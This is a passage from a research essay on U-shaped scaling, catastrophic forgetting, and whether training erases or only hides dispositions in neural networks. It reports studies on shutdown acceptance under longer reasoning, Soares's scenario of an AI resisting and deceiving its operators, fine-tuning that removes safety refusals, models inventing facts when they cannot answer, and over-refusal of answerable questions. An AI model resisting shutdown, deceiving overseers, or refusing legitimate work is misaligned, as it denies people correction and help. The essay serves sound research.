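They also warn that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean the largest model has solved the task. On NeQA, even the best model scored near chance. On Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, the largest model did about as well as the smallest or worse. Each curve also has only four points, so a single small model determines where it starts.

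#### Testing the distractor explanation

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation on NeQA, a set of negated questions such as "A beagle is not a type of ...?" with the options "dog" and "pigeon". They separately measured how well models answered the ordinary version of a question and how well the models distinguished it from the negated version.

A simple formula shows how the two skills combine. Let $q$ be the chance that a model would answer the ordinary question correctly, and $n$ the chance that it takes the "not" into account. If these are independent, its accuracy on the negated question is

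$$A = nq + (1-n)(1-q)$$

The model is right if it gets both parts right or both parts wrong. With invented numbers, this produces a U:

| Model | $q$ | $n$ | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% |

As long as $n$ is below one half, getting better at ordinary questions makes the model worse at negated ones.

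Zhang and colleagues found that in two series of GPT-3 models, accuracy on ordinary questions rose fairly steadily with size, while the ability to recognize negation stayed low and then rose quickly. This supports the distractor explanation, at least for NeQA. However, they drew their 100 test questions from a set in which larger models answered the ordinary versions better than smaller models did, which made a decline on the negated versions more likely.

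Whether the models got worse with size also depended on the prompt. With plain questions, three of the four model families did. When the prompt included examples with step-by-step reasoning, all four improved with size. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the larger models must already have had much of the needed ability. The prompt acted somewhat like a reminder that brings back a hidden memory, but the examples also demonstrate how to solve the problem, so this isn't a clean test.

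### How newer models do

By 2023, GPT-4 did well on several of the tasks. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 had near-perfect scores on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, but did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, on nine of the tasks. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, but Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap when it reasoned than when it answered directly. The original contest results are therefore a poor guide to what recent models can do.

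Inverse scaling still occurs in ordinary tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 115 of 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks, with models of up to 405 billion parameters. The average effect on those problems was large, partly because the average includes only problems on which larger models did worse.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling in 19 models that answer questions about images. They compared pairs of models from the same family on particular kinds of question, and the smaller model had a clear advantage in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. On jigsaw puzzles, for example, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while one with 30 billion scored 60%. The larger model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, but the 4-billion-parameter model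 also scored 22 percentage points higher than a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters at once.

Where Saxena and colleagues found inverse scaling, 87% of the curves across a model family's sizes changed direction at least once. Curves that rise and then fall count too, so the U-shaped share may be lower. Some of the 375 cases may also be due to chance, because only about a third were statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons.

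An average can hide opposite trends, as it did with children's verbs. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) found that as models grew, performance on hard questions followed a U shape, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and then rose steadily. At first the two trends canceled out, so overall performance looked flat.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

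Reasoning models usually do better when they reason for longer, but Gema and colleagues built tasks on which they do worse. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and has to answer how many fruits you have. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements when the researchers didn't set how long it reasoned. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

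When a model chooses how long to reason, confusion may cause the long reasoning rather than result from it. This may explain why, on logic puzzles, all nine models did worse in their longer attempts when they chose the length, but several did better with more reasoning when the researchers set a budget. But confusion can't fully explain Opus 4's errors on the fruit question, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the budget.

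Longer reasoning can also change how a model responds to questions about its own shutdown. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 47% of its answers, down from 60%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

Later papers look for the point where further reasoning stops helping. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that only adds unnecessary length from reasoning that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts the reasoning off at successive points and tests the model's answer at each. The loss from overthinking is the highest accuracy at any point minus the accuracy at the end. This difference can never be negative, so chance variation alone will tend to produce some apparent loss.

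This reasoning does not change the model's weights, so a model that answers correctly after a short chain of reasoning and wrongly after a long one has not lost the ability to answer correctly. Starting over or stopping earlier can bring the correct answer back.

### Several networks or one?

A dip across model sizes involves no loss, because each size is a separate model. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did not develop from the 1-billion-parameter one, so it could not have lost an ability that the smaller model had. Nor did the 540-billion-parameter model develop from the 62-billion-parameter one. The four Pythia models that completed "Smiles indicate" differently are also separate models. Studies of children balancing blocks compare different individuals too, but every nine-year-old was once six, so a child could lose an ability between those ages.

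| Curve across | What differs along the curve | What a dip and recovery can show about survival |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | The network | Nothing, because no network lost the behavior |
| Lengths of reasoning | The text the model writes before answering | The ability remains in the weights but does not show |
| Checkpoints | The weights of one network | One network lost a behavior and regained it, but not whether it was hidden or relearned |

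Only a curve across checkpoints can show U-shaped learning, and then only if the network starts with the correct behavior.

#### Getting worse during training

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models at eight checkpoints each, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens of training. They used ten of the prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, got worse during training on eight of the twelve tasks. The evidence was clear for five of these, including Memo Trap and Hindsight Neglect, and weaker for the other three.

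This model had been among the best on Resisting Correction before its performance fairly suddenly fell. Because this was a single network, the fall means that it got worse at the task. But these are mainly declines without recoveries, and the researchers chose tasks already known to cause trouble for larger models. Eight widely spaced checkpoints could also miss a short dip.

McKenzie and colleagues found recoveries when they followed Anthropic models through 15 training checkpoints. On Resisting Correction, most of the models got worse and then better. The largest did too, but declined again near the end of training. Accuracy on Modus Tollens flipped several times, perhaps because all the correct answers are "Yes" and a small change in the model's preference for that answer could reverse nearly all its responses.

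#### Inside one dip

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined what happens inside a network during a dip. The models had to complete sentences that mention one person once and another twice. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", not the repeated name, "John". The accuracy of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters began near chance, fell to 32% after 2,000 training steps, and later became almost perfect. The model's prediction error on ordinary text kept falling throughout the dip. Nine other training runs at this size also fell below chance.

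The researchers traced the dip to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to the current one. At the low point, some heads copied the repeated name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers replaced these heads' output with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the preference for the wrong name weakened in all four networks they tested.

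In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, another head suppresses the repeated name. At the low point, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention and barely suppressed the name. Transplanting the mature head's weights into the early checkpoints of three models produced 35–68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. Much of the network could therefore use suppression before the head that supplies it had developed.

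This is good evidence for something like the distractor explanation within a single network, because the model learned the easy habit of copying before it learned to suppress that habit. But it isn't U-shaped learning, because the model began near chance and had no correct behavior to lose. Its later success came from a new ability.

#### A loss after the training text changed

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) describes a clearer loss. Researchers further trained Llama 2, a finished 7-billion-parameter model, on Basque. When the new text contained no English, the model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. It then improved slowly but remained far below its original level. The decline was mild when some English was included.

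This network did have the ability before it got worse, and later regained part of it. The slow improvement could mean that it was relearning the ability from the Basque text or regaining access to an ability it had kept. A savings test would compare its progress with that of a network that trained on the same text but had never had the ability.

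## When a trained network loses a behavior, is the behavior erased or hidden?

Llama 2 suddenly lost an ability when its training text switched to Basque. This is an example of catastrophic interference, the sharp loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989. Later tests showed that much of the old learning often survives, although new learning had at first seemed to erase it.

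### Forgetting how to add one

McCloskey and Cohen trained a connectionist network on sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 5, until it got all of them right, then trained it on sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero after 15. People who learn a new list of word pairs forget an old list much more gradually.

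The network forgot because both sets of sums used the same weights. Each digit switched on three neighboring input units, and consecutive digits shared two of them. The sums 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 therefore shared five of their six digit units, so training the network to answer 7 to 2 + 5 also pushed its answer to 1 + 5 toward 7. The ones were no longer in the training set to correct this.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the experiment and added a savings test. After the network had lost the ones, they trained it on the ones again together with the threes, which were new to it. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes, but over the first five passes the network did about as well on the threes, so most of the quick recovery was probably ordinary learning. The network did better on the ones only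 after longer training. The two sets were equally hard for networks trained on both from the start, so this later advantage is evidence of savings, meaning that some trace of the ones had survived.

Forgetting can also be more complete. French notes that later studies found networks whose old learning did not come back quickly, and describes what may be a similar case in rats. The rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. The second switch took as long as the first, so they showed no savings from having already learned the 40-second delay. Rats that had learned both delays at the same time could later switch between them quickly.

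### Reviving memories by retraining on others

A savings test retrains a network on the lost material, which makes it hard to separate what survived from what was just relearned. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, avoided this problem by retraining a network on some of the lost items and testing it on the others.

The researchers trained a network to link 100 pairs of random patterns, then trained it on five new pairs, which disrupted the old ones. When they retrained it on some of the old pairs, the other old pairs improved almost as much early in the retraining, even when only ten pairs were retrained. Because the patterns were random, retraining on one pair could not teach the network the answer to another, so the weights must still have held information about the pairs that were not retrained.

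Hinton and Plaut explain that each pair depends on many weights, and that the new training had moved those weights away from the values that worked. Retraining on any old pair moves them part of the way back, which helps the other old pairs too. For a simple network without a hidden layer, they calculated that retraining on one pair improves another by a quarter as much, on average, as retraining on that other pair directly. If the network retrains on 50 pairs, each of these benefits from its own lesson and 49 others, while an unpracticed pair benefits from all 50. The ratio of the two improvements is

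$$\frac{50 \times 0.25}{1 + 49 \times 0.25} = \frac{12.5}{13.25} \approx 0.94$$

With ten retrained pairs, the same formula gives about 0.77. The calculation applies only to the start of retraining. It also assumes that the weights are disturbed at random, but new training may change them in a non-random way.

The recovery can also be temporary. Hinton and Plaut gave each connection a second weight that changed quickly and then decayed to zero. Retraining brought back the old pairs, but the new pairs returned once these fast weights decayed. Similarly, the mice with tagged memory cells froze only while the laser was on.

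### Recovery before the lost text returns

Large language models can recover lost material before they train on it again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 randomly chosen news articles, one at a time, with ten training steps on each. They went through the articles five times in the same order.

In the second round, the model's prediction error on the first article rose as it trained on the others, as one would expect. But at about the 60th article the error began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had undone more than half of the loss. The researchers measured the effect with a recovery score:

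$$\text{recovery} = \frac{l_{\text{max}} - l_{\text{before}}}{l_{\text{max}} - l_{\text{after}}}$$

Here $l_{\text{after}}$ is the error just after training on an article, $l_{\text{max}}$ is the highest error that follows, and $l_{\text{before}}$ is the error just before the article returns. If the error rises from 1 to 3 and then falls to 1.8, the score is 1.2/2, or 0.6.

The effect depends on several conditions:

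- **A fixed order.** When the researchers shuffled the articles in each round, the error on the first article kept rising until it returned.
- **Size.** Recovery was much stronger in a model with 410 million parameters than in one with 160 million, and larger models generally showed more of it. Models trained from scratch needed at least eight layers, and at least 512 numbers to represent each token.
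- **Thorough learning.** More training steps on each article strengthened the effect, and longer articles weakened it.

Pretraining also strengthened the recovery, but some models without it recovered too, as did some image models.

The researchers propose that the model comes to represent articles close together in the cycle in similar ways, so training on one also reduces the error on its neighbors. The model's weights move in a spiral, and shortly before an article returns, they come close to their values from when the model last trained on it. Training on the article after a lost one helps almost as much as training on the one before it, so the model is not predicting which article comes next, although the researchers call the effect "anticipatory recovery". They reproduced the effect in a very simple mathematical model, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain why it is strongest in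 language models.

Training on the neighboring articles improved the model's performance on the lost article, even though they don't contain its text. This is good evidence that the model had kept some hidden information about the lost article. The rest of the recovery came only when the model trained on that article again, and could have been relearning. Language models don't normally train on the same few texts in a fixed cycle, so this kind of recovery may be rare in practice.

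### Facts that a model can no longer report

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a model can keep facts it has almost entirely stopped reporting. They trained a language model on statements about the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about those people. When they began training it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

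The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could not supply the answers. A copy from step 150 still got nearly 100% right. A copy from the end of the new training got 96%, compared with only about 20% for the model at that point without retraining. The retraining worked as a reminder, which shows that the facts were hidden rather than erased.

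What happened to the model's ability to answer questions is less clear. Training on half of the old questions is a lot of practice, and may have retaught the model how to use its facts. Zheng and colleagues distinguish knowledge from "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. The facts could have survived throughout while the model lost and relearned part of this ability.

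Researchers also disagree about where the problem arises. Zheng and colleagues trace it largely to the layers nearest the input. Keeping those layers fixed raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) instead describes internal representations that stay intact but become disconnected from the model's output.

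Zheng and colleagues report a similar recovery of safety behavior. A small amount of further training had reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of a hidden disposition, because the researchers don't compare the model with one that never had safety training, which might also learn to refuse from ten examples. The score also measures only how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

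### Forgetting that reverses itself

The clearest case of a hidden behavior comes from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also used invented people, but divided them into two groups. For each kind of question, such as where someone comes from, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. After the model had learned both groups, the researchers trained it only on new people, whose answers all came from B's half.

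The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The new training included nothing about group A, so the model could not have relearned the group A facts.

#### How new facts hide old ones

Questions about where people come from all look alike, so the model represents them in similar ways. In a simplified version of the model, the input for fact $i$ is

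$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the part that all facts share, $e_i$ is the part specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much they share. At first, the new facts all call for the same correction, which is to favor answers from B's half. Because of the shared part, this correction also changes the model's response to every old fact, and the change is faster when $\alpha$ is larger.

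Invented scores for one person in group A show the result. The model gives the answer with the highest score:

| Possible answer | Before the new training | During the collapse | With the shared change removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (correct, from A's half) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Denver (from A's half) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chicago (from B's half) | 2 | 6 | 2 |

During the collapse the model outputs "Chicago" but still ranks Boston above Denver, so it retains the information that distinguishes this person from others in group A.

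The recovery depends on normalization, a step in which the network rescales its internal representation to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, when the shared part grows, the part specific to each fact shrinks. This helps at first, because the specific parts for the new people point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shared part gets in the way and training reduces it, which also makes the old facts available again. In the simplified model, the old facts never recovered without normalization.

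Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by inspecting the full model and intervening in it. When they subtracted the shared change from its scores for group A, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The shared change had therefore hidden all the old facts together, reversibly, while separate changes gradually erased individual facts.

#### A model trained on real text

The researchers found the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. When they trained it on invented people with randomly chosen attributes, its recall of real facts collapsed and then recovered. After training on real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never recovered on their own, but removing a single component of the change training made to each weight matrix restored most of them. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

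Palit and colleagues think the products caused the difference because a product is a clue to its manufacturer. The shared change remains useful for learning such facts, so training never reverses it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways. Still, the result shows that many facts can stay hidden in a model throughout training, with no sign of recovery.

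### When one method replaces another

A network can also lose a behavior without getting worse at the task it trains on. Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and others reported that this ability can appear during training and later fade. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines how this happens in a small two-layer transformer.

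The network received two labeled handwritten characters, then a third of the same kind as one of them, and had to label the third. It could find the matching character and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or it could use what it had learned about the character in earlier training to choose between the two given labels.

Both methods give the correct answer on the training data. To distinguish them, the researchers swapped the two labels. A network that copies then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on earlier training gives the usual one. The network mostly copied early in training, but by the end it almost always gave the usual label.

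The researchers then combined layers from different checkpoints. When they paired the final second layer with earlier versions of the first, the network behaved much as it had at those earlier points, including when it copied. Fixing the first layer at any point stopped the change in behavior. The second layer had therefore stayed almost unchanged and was reused for the new method, while the first layer had taken on a different role. Part of the mechanism behind copying survived, although the disposition to copy did not remain intact.

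This surviving part could speed up relearning. A new network trained on a task that only copying can solve made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the original network's second layer from the end of training. That looks like savings, but second layers from networks trained only on the other method also helped when taken from the middle of training. Faster learning therefore does not prove that a trace of the old behavior survived, because the two methods may need some of the same parts.

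The loss was also avoidable, since copying remained the network's main method when one of the two labeled characters was exactly the same image as the third.

### The pull of pretraining

Behavior that developers want to remove can persist through further training, just as useful knowledge can. Language models first learn from a huge body of text, much of it false or harmful, and developers then fine-tune them on a far smaller set of examples of good behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behavior when training continues. They call this tendency elasticity.

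One theory treats a trained model as two springs joined end to end, one for each dataset it learned from. The same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one, and a large dataset acts like a stiff spring. Further training changes how well the model fits each earlier dataset by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data changes 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. The exact ratio should not be taken literally, because the theory treats the model as if it learned from all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after the other.

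Ji and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on a smaller number of negative reviews. The models with the most positive training started out the most positive, but they became negative fastest and ended up more negative than the others. Training on safe and unsafe answers produced a similar pattern. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the theory's explanation, which is that deeper alignment moves a model further from its pretrained state and so creates a stronger pull back toward it.

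The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, but it then slowed in both cases. Ji and colleagues interpret the slowdown as a sign that the models were close to their pretrained behavior and resisted further change.

The experiment resembles a savings test, but it has no comparison group of models that never had the old tendency. Negative reviews teach a negative tone directly, so a model could become negative without returning to anything it had learned.

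A second experiment compared training a model forward, on answers from a later checkpoint, with training it backward, on answers from an earlier one. Backward training gave lower error for all three models and all three datasets, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). But the two directions used different answers, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may simply have been easier to predict. Together, the experiments make it plausible that fine-tuning often hides pretrained tendencies instead of erasing them, but they are weaker evidence than the recovery of group A's facts.

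Behavioral tests alone also cannot show whether training has erased an unwanted disposition or only hidden it. Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score went from 100% to 0% and back to 99%, with very little training each time. The model may still have had its disposition to refuse harmful requests when it scored 0%, and for the same reason it may still have had its disposition to comply with them when it scored 99%.

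## What do these cases imply for dispositions trained into AI systems?

A few examples were enough to bring back Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. Some AI researchers worry that an AI system could suddenly become far more capable without its good behavior keeping up, and that nobody would get the chance to repair the loss.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) calls this jump the "sharp left turn" and imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for being shut down, and to give good answers to moral questions. Then one system starts to solve problems far outside its training, in fields such as physics and biotechnology. Its skills carry over, but its acceptance of shutdown doesn't, and it begins to resist and deceive its operators.

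Soares expects this because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls a system's goals toward what people want. Shutdown would also interfere with almost any goal, so a better planner has more reason to avoid it. The main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave human ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these led them to leave more offspring. Once people understood reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their aim.

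On Soares's view, the jump reveals that the system's alignment was shallow all along, which is not quite the same as erasing a good disposition. OpenMind's systems would resemble the styrofoam dish that broke when struck but was never fragile. Evidence that dispositions survive reorganization would not be reassuring here, because the system never had the disposition in question. Soares's remedies do match two of the four fates, since developers would have to keep the system aligned through the turn or align it again afterward.

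Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. For most of prehistory, nearly everything an individual learned died with them, and the jump came when culture removed this bottleneck. Pope estimates that a brain updates itself about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation. If culture passes on even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they already use most of their computing power to train the network itself.

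Pope also argues that modern people learned from scratch in the modern environment, which makes them a separate training run rather than a trained system that lost its disposition in a new environment. Pope counts a precedent only if its mechanism carries over to AI. By that rule, learning within one lifetime tells us more about AI than evolution does, although Pope calls beating evolution a very low bar. Children's loss and recovery of correct verb forms would then be a better precedent than modern people's use of condoms.

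Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and expects no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance, but still urges researchers to pick pairs and measure the interference.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy but remains worried. Byrnes imagines a designer who gave humans their drives 100,000 years ago and returns today to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. People still have those drives, but their own inventions have given them options the designer never tested. An AI that kept making discoveries and building on them would likewise change its own circumstances.

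Optimists answer that knowing what one wants is easier than knowing how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one, so an AI could learn human preferences about things that nobody can yet do. Byrnes accepts this but asks whether the AI's motivation to respect those preferences would last as its ideas and options kept changing. Byrnes leans pessimistic and finds no historical precedent for what happens when developers fix particular learned concepts as a system's permanent goals.

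### Two arguments from precedent

Children, insects and smaller networks might seem to supply part of the missing precedent. The hopeful argument runs:

1. Some learners have kept or regained a learned disposition through a large reorganization. Blackiston and colleagues found that moths avoided an odor they had learned to avoid as caterpillars, and children return to "went".
2. An AI system that acquires a new way of solving problems reorganizes in a relevantly similar way.
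3. So the system's good dispositions may survive the change or return after it.

The worried argument has the same form:

1. Some learners have stopped showing a learned disposition after a large reorganization. Poppinga and colleagues found no sign in adult flies of what they had learned as larvae, and McCloskey and Cohen's network stopped adding one correctly when it learned to add two.
2. An AI system that acquires a new way of solving problems reorganizes in a relevantly similar way.
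3. So the system's good dispositions may vanish.

No author seems to have made either argument in this form, so both are reconstructions. Several works make similar points. *Double descent in human learning* (2023) compares children's U-shaped learning with a dip in neural networks' performance, but does not address whether a trained disposition lasts. The forum discussion *It is not that human values are particularly stable* considers how people cope when their picture of the world changes, and whether AI designers could use the same method. One participant doubts that what people get from evolution and experience would carry over to AI.

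In *Self-Improvising Memory*, Levin (2024) uses metamorphosis to argue that animals reinterpret their memories rather than simply storing them and reading them back. A caterpillar's lesson about where to find leaves is useless to a butterfly, which drinks nectar and moves a completely different body. The new body has to reinterpret the old memory trace, turning "leaves" into "food", so memory preserves "salience, not fidelity". Levin suggests the idea could help engineers design new kinds of AI, but does not apply it to the behavior that developers train into a model.

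If Levin is right, the hopeful argument needs more than the survival of a trained disposition. A system might keep the gist of "be honest about what you don't know" but reinterpret it as "sound modest", which would be worse than useless. However, the evidence for reinterpretation is thin. Blackiston and colleagues' moths avoided the same odor in the same apparatus as they had as caterpillars, so they had to carry out the old response with a new body but did not have to reinterpret the lesson.

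Both conclusions are only about what may happen, so both can be true, and few people would dispute either. The first premises also hold, though less firmly than some writers assume. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), for instance, states as fact that moths and decapitated flatworms keep their memories, but the evidence for flatworms is weak. The main disagreement is over the second premise. Four features of the earlier cases help determine whether a given AI system resembles the learners that recovered or the ones that didn't.

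#### Does correct feedback continue after the change?

Continued feedback on the original behavior is the most dependable way to recover it, and it works even if the change has erased the disposition. Children hear "went" throughout the dip, and Rumelhart and McClelland's network kept training on its first ten verbs. Feedback is not always necessary, though. The moths had none, and Palit and colleagues' model partly recovered its old facts while training only on new ones.

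AI developers can keep supplying examples of good behavior. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, which in turn shapes the network's internal structure. If so, later data that leave out the good behavior will also shape that structure.

The feedback also has to be correct. Any adult can tell that "goed" is wrong, but people may be unable to judge a system's work once it goes beyond what they understand. Byrnes disagrees here with those who expect humans to stay involved at every step. If an AI makes discoveries on its own, its teachers may no longer know what to correct.

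#### Does the old structure physically persist?

Hardly any of the relevant connections in the fly last from larva to adult, but a whole layer of Singh and colleagues' network survived when one method replaced another. When an AI system is trained further, it starts from its existing weights, so it should usually be closer to the network than to the fly.

But a jump in capability could also come from training a new model. Pope notes that developers train each new AI from scratch, and Byrnes thinks the jump might come from a training run that starts with random weights. Such a model has no earlier disposition to keep, hide or lose, so neither argument from precedent applies to it, and its developers have to teach it the good behavior from the beginning.

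Persistence also doesn't guarantee use, as the six-year-olds with their theory about balance suggest.

#### Is the disposition an exception or part of the regular pattern?

"Went" is vulnerable to being replaced by "goed" because hundreds of other verbs form the past tense with "-ed". In Sabatelli's experiment, the dip was much deeper when exceptions were rare. For an AI system, following instructions is part of the regular pattern because nearly every task rewards it, but accepting shutdown is an exception because most tasks reward finishing the job.

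One can restate Soares's argument with effective pursuit of goals as the regular pattern and trained restraints as exceptions to it. The precedents then suggest making the restraints common in training. They don't show that this would be enough, because a capable planner might have a reason to get rid of a restraint, whereas a child who learns "go" has no reason to get rid of "went".

#### Can the system do harm, or influence its own training, during the dip?

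A child who says "goed" hurts nobody and can't change how adults speak. An AI system already in use can do damage during a dip that lasts only hours, and it can affect what it learns next, for instance if developers train it on text it wrote. Pope considers this feedback the riskier way for capabilities to jump because it could carry a system away from human values, but thinks the risk is manageable.

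Among the earlier cases, only the robots with two swapped commands produced their own training examples. They recovered, but the researchers controlled their rewards. None of the cases involves a learner that can interfere with its teacher. This gap weakens the hopeful argument more than the pessimistic one, because recovery takes time and requires the teaching to continue.

### A model that stops admitting uncertainty

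Suppose developers train a model to say when it can't answer a question. A user writes that a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The right response is to ask what the dog weighs. The developers then train the model to reason step by step, and it becomes much better at mathematics.

Something close to this has happened. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the source of the dog example, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two were chat models that developers had trained further on reasoning, and these declined to answer 24% less on average than the originals. Allowing longer reasoning generally made this worse. The researchers also tested one model after successive stages of training. The early stages made it better at admitting uncertainty on most kinds of question, but the last, which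 rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, made it worse. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that such training could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%.

These results are the kind of measurement Pope asked for, and they show an advance in capability interfering with a good disposition. That advance, reasoning training, was not among Pope's eleven.

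If every training problem has an answer, saying "I don't know" never earns a reward. When Shi and colleagues made 10% of the problems unanswerable, the refusals largely came back, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to factual questions outside mathematics. But the unanswerable problems were part of the reasoning training, so they may have kept the disposition to refuse from fading. The experiment doesn't test whether a model that has lost the disposition would recover it.

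Rewards alone may not revive a behavior that has disappeared completely, because training can't reward a response that the model never gives. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes one way around this. The researchers first trained a small model on about equal numbers of written examples of answering and declining, and only then used rewards.

The old disposition to decline seems to be at least partly hidden. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models' intermediate steps often expressed doubt, but the models then made up the missing information and gave a firm answer. A carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) made models decline more often without changing any weights. This is weak evidence that the disposition survives, because the prompt also tells the model what to do, and Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt fixes the models' reasoning about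 uncertainty. A savings test would be more informative. It would measure whether the model relearns to decline faster than a similar model that had never learned to.

Unanswerable questions are rare in mathematics training, so declining to answer is an exception, like the irregular past tense "went". Raising the share of unanswerable questions can help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) retrained models on a mixture in which about 60% of questions were unanswerable, and also rewarded brevity. The retrained models declined more accurately and used 591 tokens on an unanswerable question instead of 1,261.

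Training that emphasizes an exception too much can lead a model to treat it as the rule, a kind of overregularization in reverse. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that developers had trained specifically to decline. One with 3 billion parameters correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. It declined 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which the version without this training had answered correctly. A developer who restores a lost disposition in a hurry may therefore get a cruder one.

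During the dip, a model that guesses a dog's weight to calculate a dose may recommend a dangerous amount, and its confident tone makes the mistake hard to notice. If the developers also use its answers to train the next model, that model learns from the guesses. This harm can occur even if the model has no goals of its own. The developers can prevent most of the damage by testing the model on unanswerable questions before they release it or reuse its output.

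The comparison with "went" is useful for this model because it correctly suggests that a general method will displace a rare exception, and that continued examples of the exception correct this. But the experiments on language models establish both points directly, without relying on evidence from children.

### Objections and replies

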